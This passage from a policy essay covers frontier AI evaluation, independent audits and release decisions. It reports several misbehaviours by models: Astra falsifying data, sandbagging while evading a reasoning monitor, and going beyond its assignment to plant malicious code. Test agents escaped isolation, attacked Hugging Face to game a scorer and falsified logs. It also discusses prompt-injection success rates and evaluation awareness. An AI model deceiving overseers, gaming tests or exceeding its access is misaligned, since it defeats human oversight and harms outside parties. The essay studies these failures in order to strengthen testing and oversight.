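Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The second result puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.015%, or 1,500 failures in 10 million uses, but only for prompts with that explanation. At the rate Apollo found without it, the same number of uses would produce about 17,000 failures.

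The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. A thousand repetitions of one prompt reveal little about other prompts. If the scoring catches only half the failures, the upper bound doubles.

A low failure rate per attempt is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers keep trying until something works. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an automated attacker that makes 10,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a security company, used a set of selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time. The tests used different attacks, but the number of attempts probably explains part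 of the gap.

### How tests mislead

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of these flaws were in its training data, which may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of its improvement over that model.

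The test set-up can also reveal answers. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, the name of a software setting showed how many options were correct, and some earlier versions of the model inferred this.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. On the test of hands-on biology knowledge, Astra's unadjusted score was below the threshold only because it refused so many questions. A model could also hold back deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra did this only on instruction, but the result makes any low score harder to trust. A low score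 is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score on new questions is that the model has it.

Results from a narrow test may not carry over even to a similar one. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with an off-limits system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI tried a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. If AISI had run only 100 of those trials, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

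Models also increasingly recognise tests, which may change how they behave. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of runs at one level of effort and 51% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how closely its conduct matches what its developers intend.

AISI had the opposite worry, that Astra might have attacked only because it correctly judged the targets to be simulated. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their assignments. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could therefore still attack real ones.

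More realistic tests help because models are less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to models, had Astra produce the next step in each, and simulated the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, much less than in Apollo's tests. Outside testers can't easily copy the method, because they don't have a company's records of real use.

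Finally, the product can change after the test. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra, and Apollo tested a nearly final version. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the card describing "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that runs continuously has opportunities that the same model didn't have in a short test. Developers should therefore repeat the relevant tests when they retrain a model or change its tools or safeguards.

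### Agents that attacked outside systems

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a large run of ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal server and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

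Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment.

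The investigators, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable, so the counts are estimates.

The agents that breached Hugging Face also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Modal's statement that nobody had compromised its own platform and that the customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet.

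OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had used the same server to communicate in May and caused an outage there in early July, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

These events suggest some rules for anyone who runs such tests:

1. **Check that the tasks are possible.** Impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to look for another way to pass.
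2. **Treat every shared service as a possible way out.** OpenAI's later ExploitGym tests kept the environment offline and didn't let agents install software.
3. **Decide beforehand what will stop the test.** Unexpected communication between agents should be enough, and someone on duty should have the authority to act on it.
4. **Keep logs where the agents can't change them.** About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.
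5. **Prepare to warn outsiders.** Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told reporters that laboratories and government testers need to be able to contain and monitor escapes and disclose them to the people affected. She said that no such ability existed.

Strict containment can make a test less informative. In AISI's simulation, other AI models produced all the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra couldn't reach a real system. This was much safer than using a live network, but Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. Testers could begin with a simulation and move to more realistic systems only if the model behaves well.

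Isolation may also fail against a model that is good at finding flaws in it. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The model's own conduct therefore matters during a test as well as after release. Small testing organisations face the problem too. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that the company's agents had already achieved results like those in the Hugging Face breach without needing the latest models.

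### Testing before internal use

The July run included a model that OpenAI was using internally. A test in the weeks before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A company's own staff can give a model access to valuable systems long before release.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An Astra model must pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before the company makes it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors all its tool use, and alerts people who can stop the work. It paused projects that didn't meet these rules until they did. OpenAI doesn't explain in the system card what result would make a model fail the alignment tests, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

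A developer has to run a model to test it, so the first tests happen when the developer knows least about the danger. It makes sense to start with a few agents in the most isolated environment, then let a small group of staff use the model under close monitoring. If the safeguards aren't ready for the next stage, the developer can wait. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks could include "pacing capabilities when needed".

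### What government institutes test

AISI tests both what models can do and how they behave. Besides the simulated hacking exercise, it examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that takes about 31 minutes of work. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it was doing.

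AISI didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it warned that leaked questions might have inflated the mathematics result. It had limited time, though OpenAI's card doesn't state how many days, and couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. AISI had access to the model's raw reasoning for some of the work. In Astra's long hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that ordinary users would see were missing.

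In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It concentrates on national security, especially cybersecurity and biological risks. Hatheway wants public testing to also cover areas such as privacy and the reliability of information, and doubts that CAISI is independent enough of industry. A June executive order asked companies for earlier access to their models.

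CAISI's findings are harder to learn about. OpenAI's card has sections on AISI's results for Astra but none on CAISI's, so readers can't tell from it whether CAISI tested the model, for how long or with what access. Some secrecy is reasonable when a result describes an unfixed flaw in important software. But an institute could still publish the dates and subjects of its tests and the version of the model it tested.

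CAISI and AISI belong to an international network with members in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America. In 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance for outside testers. According to AISI, the guidance covers how to choose tests that fit their purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and keep logs. The members plan to work next on testing agents, and they agree much less about the right methods for that.

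### What to write into law

Evaluators disagree about how much their tests can show. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative about conditions outside the test, but thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said test results were among the best evidence available about model safety.

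These doubts are a good reason to keep specific tests and pass marks out of statutes. In the Astra card alone, OpenAI retired five tests and considered dropping two more. If a law had made ExploitBench compulsory, developers would now have to run a test on which the leading model scores 100%. Canada's AI Safety Institute also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

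The doubts are a weaker objection to a duty to test at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be. Better science won't give an evaluator more days with a model if the company has already fixed the launch date. A legislature could divide the work like this:

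| The law could require | Researchers should keep revising |
|---|---|
| A written threat model, with thresholds set before testing | Which tasks stand in for a harm, and which scores are worrying |
| Tests before wide internal use, before release and after major changes | How to draw out a model's full ability |
| Isolated test systems, someone with authority to stop a test, and prompt warnings to victims | How to contain large groups of capable agents |
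| A minimum period and adequate access for outside testers | How to test models that recognise tests |
| Records of the version, tools, attempts, time and results | The format of reports and the best measures of uncertainty |

The minimum period is the easiest of these to specify. A law could make AEF-1's 20 business days the default for a new frontier model, with less time for small updates. The drawback is that this would delay some releases by several weeks, but a shorter period can leave tests unfinished, as it did when AISI tested Astra.

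Containment is the most urgent issue. Evaluators don't yet know how to guarantee that capable agents will stay inside a test, so the law shouldn't require perfect isolation. It can require developers to check for known escape routes, stop the test when an alarm shows that agents have found a new one, and tell anyone whose systems the agents reached. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June without any scientific advance.

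## Independent review of models and developers

Most of the evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI, and the outside testers worked with the versions, time and information that OpenAI gave them. Independent review should make the public less dependent on a company's word. A reviewer can examine how the developer reached its conclusions, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, or test the same claims by other methods. Either approach can mislead if the reviewer sees too little or has a reason to please the company. Whoever commissions a review has to address both problems in the contract, and readers should look for those terms before trusting the conclusion.

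### How much a reviewer can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident a reader can be in a review. The levels depend largely on how much access the reviewer has. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, and white-box access includes its weights and internal activity.

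| Level | Time | Access to models | Documents and people | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; written reasoning | Overview of safeguards, organisation chart, written statements by the company, interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box; samples of training and testing logs; all safeguards removable | Full safety arguments, decision records, past incidents, some training data, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
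| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for every model, with continuous monitoring | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety, training data | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and checks on the chips | Several separate teams with full access and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

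Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as very uncertain.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, sells Heron with a filter that blocks requests about weapons, while its own engineers use a stronger model with no filter. An AAL-1 review of Heron could show that the filter is easy to get around. Reviewers would probably miss the internal model if Larkfield didn't mention it, because at this level they accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

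An AAL-2 reviewer would compare Larkfield's written policy with its release records and with what staff say in interviews. That could reveal that nobody applies the policy to internal models. But the reviewer sees only samples and assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 the reviewer also accounts for the company's use of computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as a gap. An AAL-4 review should find the hidden model even if Larkfield had falsified its records.

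A good result at AAL-1 is therefore evidence about one product for a short time. The company may have a riskier model elsewhere, connect the reviewed one to a new tool the following week, or guard its weights badly even though it protects its public service well. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, estimated that companies could buy an AAL-1 review immediately and an AAL-2 review within months. It considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but said both might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. The main obstacle is proving that the evidence given to reviewers is complete. An employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, and an outsider may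 find no trace of either. The records that would reveal such acts are often the ones a company most wants to keep from rivals and thieves. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove facts about a model without revealing anything else, but the methods are still too slow for frontier models.

Several of the authors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that review AI companies, so they would gain if companies bought more reviews. They also know first-hand what reviewers get to see, which few other people do.

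### Access in 2025 and since

The same group surveyed practice as of December 2025, using published documents and their own experience. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. A few tested models before release, as when OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5. They usually had at most a few weeks, and often only days, and they rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internals.

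Evaluators mostly examined models' capabilities and behavior, and seldom how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Contracts were confidential, and Google DeepMind didn't usually name its testers. Companies also changed their models without inviting the reviewers back.

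Access has improved since then, though unevenly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR says they had no editorial control.

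This was a large improvement on testing finished products, because it covered models the public couldn't use. It came before OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a different but related failure. Reviewers can't force a company to act on their warnings.

The next step is to put reviewers inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early talks with Hugging Face. The same month, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

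Brundage and colleagues suggested embedded reviewers as a simple way to monitor a company continuously. But AAL-3 also requires that reviewers have white-box access to every model, have authority to examine anything, and be paid by someone other than the company. An employee's level of access could fall well short of that, since many employees can't see everything.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

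The best-documented reviews so far concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low but not negligible for the company's models. They considered nine ways it could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data or copying itself out of the company. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

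METR's team worked on the review for about ten weeks. Anthropic gave them the unredacted report, a critical review by another Anthropic team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or other misconduct. A model that gets such penalties may learn to hide its intentions.

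Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that review can work, because the first answer could be wrong without anyone lying, and a reader of the published report could not have discovered the mistake.

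METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It was less convinced that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning, and thought the model might have recognised some alignment tests without mentioning it. In an earlier draft of the review, METR had raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained.

METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether they agreed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't publish the answers.

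METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections. It thought the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because the model recognised that they were tests, and pointed out that the model had cheated or deceived in other tests. METR also found very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

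The main evidence for such a limit was a survey of Anthropic's staff. The company reported that none of 16 participants thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all of them changed their answers. They may have misread the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The original answers were in the model's system card, so METR could find the problem without secret information, given the time and motive to compare two long documents.

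METR also recommended practical changes, such as monitoring nearly all of Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent instead of about 10%. It has since published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of automating AI research (METR, May 2026).

The arrangements for the Opus 4.6 review show what a company and a reviewer should settle in the contract:

| Term to settle | What happened with Opus 4.6 |
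|---|---|
| The claim under review | That sabotage by the model was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe; other harms were outside the scope |
| Timing | From 11 February to early March 2026, after the model's public release |
| Access | The unredacted report, an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Redactions | METR saw all five removed passages and thought that publishing them would add little to public understanding |
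| The company's power to edit | Anthropic could remove sensitive information and could veto publication altogether |
| Disclosure of edits | METR reported that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| When the conclusion expires | It extends to similar future models; METR wanted an extra condition for models that another AI developer uses at scale |

The timing limited what the review could achieve. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

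The veto is the worst term. Anthropic didn't use it, and the company let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants companies' future checks to be limited to removing confidential material. A contract should set that limit from the start and let the reviewer state how much the company removed. It should also let the reviewer follow a problem beyond the original scope and record any request the company refused.

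### Who chooses, pays and edits

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistake made with bond ratings before the financial crisis of 2008, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Companies that sold bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds' safety. A seller who disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous.

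The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 shows that consulting work can also compromise an auditor's independence. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore risked losing both fees if it criticised Enron, and it was auditing work that it had helped to design. The United States responded with a law on auditors' independence and a board to inspect audits, but the board's inspectors have continued to find auditors who complete checklists and miss larger problems.

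In AI, reviewers need access as much as money. Even a nonprofit that charges no fee can't do its work if a company refuses to show it the next model. METR receives model access and tokens from companies, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

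Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A contract can reduce that fear by naming the subjects that staff may discuss with reviewers and forbidding retaliation.

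People have proposed several remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No fees that depend on the result | Direct payment for a favourable finding | The hope of repeat business |
| A pooled fund | Dependence on one client's money | The company's control over access |
| Assignment by the state | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | The risk that officials choose badly or for political reasons |
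| Power to revoke a licence | Repeated poor work, if someone detects it | Years in which poor work may go unnoticed |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Reviewers who hope to join the company, or have just left it | A smaller pool of experts |
| Several reviewers with equal access | Reliance on one reviewer's judgement | Higher costs and more demand for scarce staff |

Pooled funding would cost the companies little. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, the fund could pay for about 60 AAL-2 reviews a year at the minimum estimated cost of $1 million each. There are far too few reviewers to do that many, so staffing would limit the number of reviews before money did. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

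Without a pool, a specialist reviewer would struggle to have enough clients to stay independent. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that worked equally for six frontier companies and nobody else would get about 17% of its fees from each.

Insurers could also pay for reviews, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't yet price catastrophic risks from frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessments. Reviews may therefore have to become common before insurers will pay for them.

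Revoking reviewers' licences works best when bad reviews lead quickly to visible failures, which is unlikely for catastrophic risk. Suppose each client of a strict reviewer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and each client of a lax one has a 2% chance. If each reviewer has three clients for five years, the strict one has an 86% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 74% chance, so a regulator that waited for failures would learn almost nothing about which was lax. A better check, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat a sample of the work.

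Of these remedies, having the state assign reviewers does the most to address the problem of companies choosing their own. It works best alongside a legal right of access and a pooled fund, because a company then can't punish a critical reviewer by withholding the next contract or access to the next model.

### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had offered to admit evaluators, many evaluators set out their own conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It appeared with more than 100 signatures, and Jefferson Public Radio counted more than 200 by October. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed it, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

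The signatories want every frontier company to give several outside organisations with different expertise the same access as its own safety staff. The evaluators should have full editorial control and be free to disclose their methods, their access, and how their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company's. No AI company should own or govern them, and they should have no other significant business with the company they review. The last condition would have ruled out Andersen's consulting for Enron, and it matters for firms like Accenture because large consultancies sell many kinds of service to technology companies.

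The Opus 4.6 review fails the letter's standard for editorial control because of the veto. The White House accord also falls short of the letter's standards because it doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

The letter would also exclude rival companies as embedded evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed the safety of each other's systems by the end of 2025. Rivals are a useful source of extra tests because they have skilled staff and plenty of computing power, and don't need a fee. But a rival could gain customers from a damaging result, or test too leniently in the hope of similar treatment. The public can't tell which way the results are biased, so mutual testing is a poor substitute for review by an organisation that doesn't sell AI models.

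Having several reviewers also helps address suspicions of bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Such views don't make a finding wrong, but a conclusion is harder to dismiss when reviewers with different views reach it from the same evidence.

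### What California and Congress would change

California has two new laws on reviewers. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The public will be able to see from the register who is auditing and how, but registration alone doesn't show that an auditor does good work. SB 813 is voluntary for developers, so the companies that most need a review can avoid one.

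In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom went much further, recommending compulsory testing by independent auditors. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, and recommended extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. These are only recommendations, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

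The panel's proposal to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors may work against the other proposals. The surcharge is a modest tax if reviews are compulsory, but it will discourage companies from buying reviews if they stay voluntary.

According to Fathom (2026), the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and hold them to the same standard as the companies they assess, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

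If companies choose their own verifiers, licensed verifiers can still compete by being lenient. Congress could have the regulator assign licensed verifiers to companies, which would remove competition for clients while keeping competition over methods.

Outside the United States, nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries and California could together persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a national one. The statement is mainly a sign of political support, because it gives reviewers no right to enter a company.

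The independence of reviewers is a strong candidate for legislation. A company gains by hiring a lenient reviewer, readers of the review can't easily tell that it has, and people outside the company bear much of the harm. A statute could cover how reviewers are chosen and paid, what they can access, and who has editorial control over their reports, all of which change slowly, and leave the methods of review to the reviewers.

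### Research without an invitation

Even a well-designed system will miss problems that its official reviewers don't think to look for. Other researchers can find some of them, but testing whether a model will help with something harmful usually means asking it to, which may breach the company's terms of use. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Researchers who tested the image generator Midjourney, for example, found many copyright violations by breaching its terms (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024).

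In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking companies for a safe harbor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as legal and technical protection for good-faith research. The legal protection would be a promise not to sue people who followed established rules for disclosing flaws. For the technical protection, the letter asked companies to let independent reviewers vet researchers' applications, so that those who followed the rules wouldn't lose their accounts.

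A company can easily promise not to sue researchers. Protecting their accounts from being blocked is harder, because an automatic system that blocks misuse may receive the same prompts from a researcher and from a criminal. Vetting solves this for researchers who apply in advance, but not for a customer who finds a flaw by accident.

Progress since then has been slow. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence by the end of 2024 that companies were keeping their promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) said that many researchers still didn't report flaws, or told only one developer about a flaw that affected several. It proposed a checklist for reporting and again asked companies to protect researchers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbors and described researchers'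 fear of suspension. Companies have expanded invitation-only access the most, which doesn't help an uninvited graduate student who finds a serious flaw.

A company doesn't need to wait for a law. It could publish a policy like this:

> We will not sue you or close your account for testing our models in good faith. Report serious flaws to the address below, do not copy other people's data or our weights, and give us 60 days to fix a dangerous flaw before you publish details. If we disagree about whether you followed these rules, an outside arbitrator will decide.

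Brundage and colleagues warn against protecting reviewers through a law that leaves neither them nor the developer liable for harm. The protection should cover testing and honest reporting, while the developer remains responsible for its product.

### Objections to compulsory review

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Financial auditing supports that worry. Voluntary reviews can also be for show, though Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent this. But if an auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own weak framework, as could happen under a law like Illinois's, the company can pass without being safe. The remedy is a minimum standard set outside the company, and a reviewer who may examine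 anything that seems relevant to that standard.

The shortage of qualified people is a more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, including about 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law requiring AAL-3 reviews of every developer immediately would mostly produce bad reviews. Lower levels are more realistic, because security firms, accountants and university researchers could do parts of the work under an experienced lead auditor. A legislature could start with the few largest developers and raise the required level on a published timetable, which would also give people a reason to train.

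Companies worry about leaks too. They have invested heavily in their weights and methods, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a problem for both sides, because reviewers also need to keep their test questions from the company, which might otherwise train on them. Ordinary precautions help considerably, such as having reviewers read documents on the company's premises, dividing the most sensitive ones among them and penalizing disclosure. METR's reviews show that a company can share unredacted reports under such terms, but they didn't involve handing over weights. White-box access will need stronger protection, and tests of systems that protect both sides have so far used only small models.

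A $300,000 review could be a serious barrier for a small company, but not for most developers that frontier laws cover. Company B, in the earlier example of legal thresholds, had revenue of $100 million, so even a $600,000 review would cost 0.6% of a year's revenue. Cost is a stronger objection to extending the duty to start-ups that build on other developers' models, but a law can exempt them. A pooled fund could pay for reviews of the occasional small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

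Some people would prefer that governments do the reviewing. Officials don't need repeat business, can get security clearances, and can have a legal right to enter developers' premises. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and is larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. But governments struggle to match the industry's salaries, and new leadership can change what an institute examines or publishes. The US equivalent, CAISI, has far fewer resources than the UK institute and tests models only by agreement with the companies.

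Government institutes want private reviewers. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. It would be sensible for public institutes to do the work that depends on state secrets, such as tests related to nuclear weapons, and for private reviewers to do most of the rest. The government would choose the reviewers, guarantee their access and repeat some of their work.

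## Deciding whether a model may be released

A disclosure, a failed test or a critical review makes people safer only if someone then delays the model, limits who can use it or withdraws it. Companies and governments have tried or proposed five arrangements for making that decision:

| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Managers, sometimes the board | Its own tests and any outside ones it invites | As fast or slowly as it likes | None for outsiders |
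| Notice to government | The company | The same, with a report to officials | No waiting period | None; officials who object need another law |
| Early access without a veto | The company, after officials have tested the model | The company's tests and the officials' | A fixed period, such as 30 days | None, since officials issue no ruling |
| Approval before release | A government agency | Both sets of tests and a legal standard | Weeks or months | A court, if the statute allows it |
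| Emergency order | A minister, an agency head or a court | Often a single incident or report | Hours or days | Usually only after the order takes effect |

California's transparency reports are a form of notice. American companies and officials tried most of the other arrangements between April and July 2026, largely with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Mythos and the company's own judgement

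On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It had first spent 24 hours checking the model's conduct, because it worried about damage to the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

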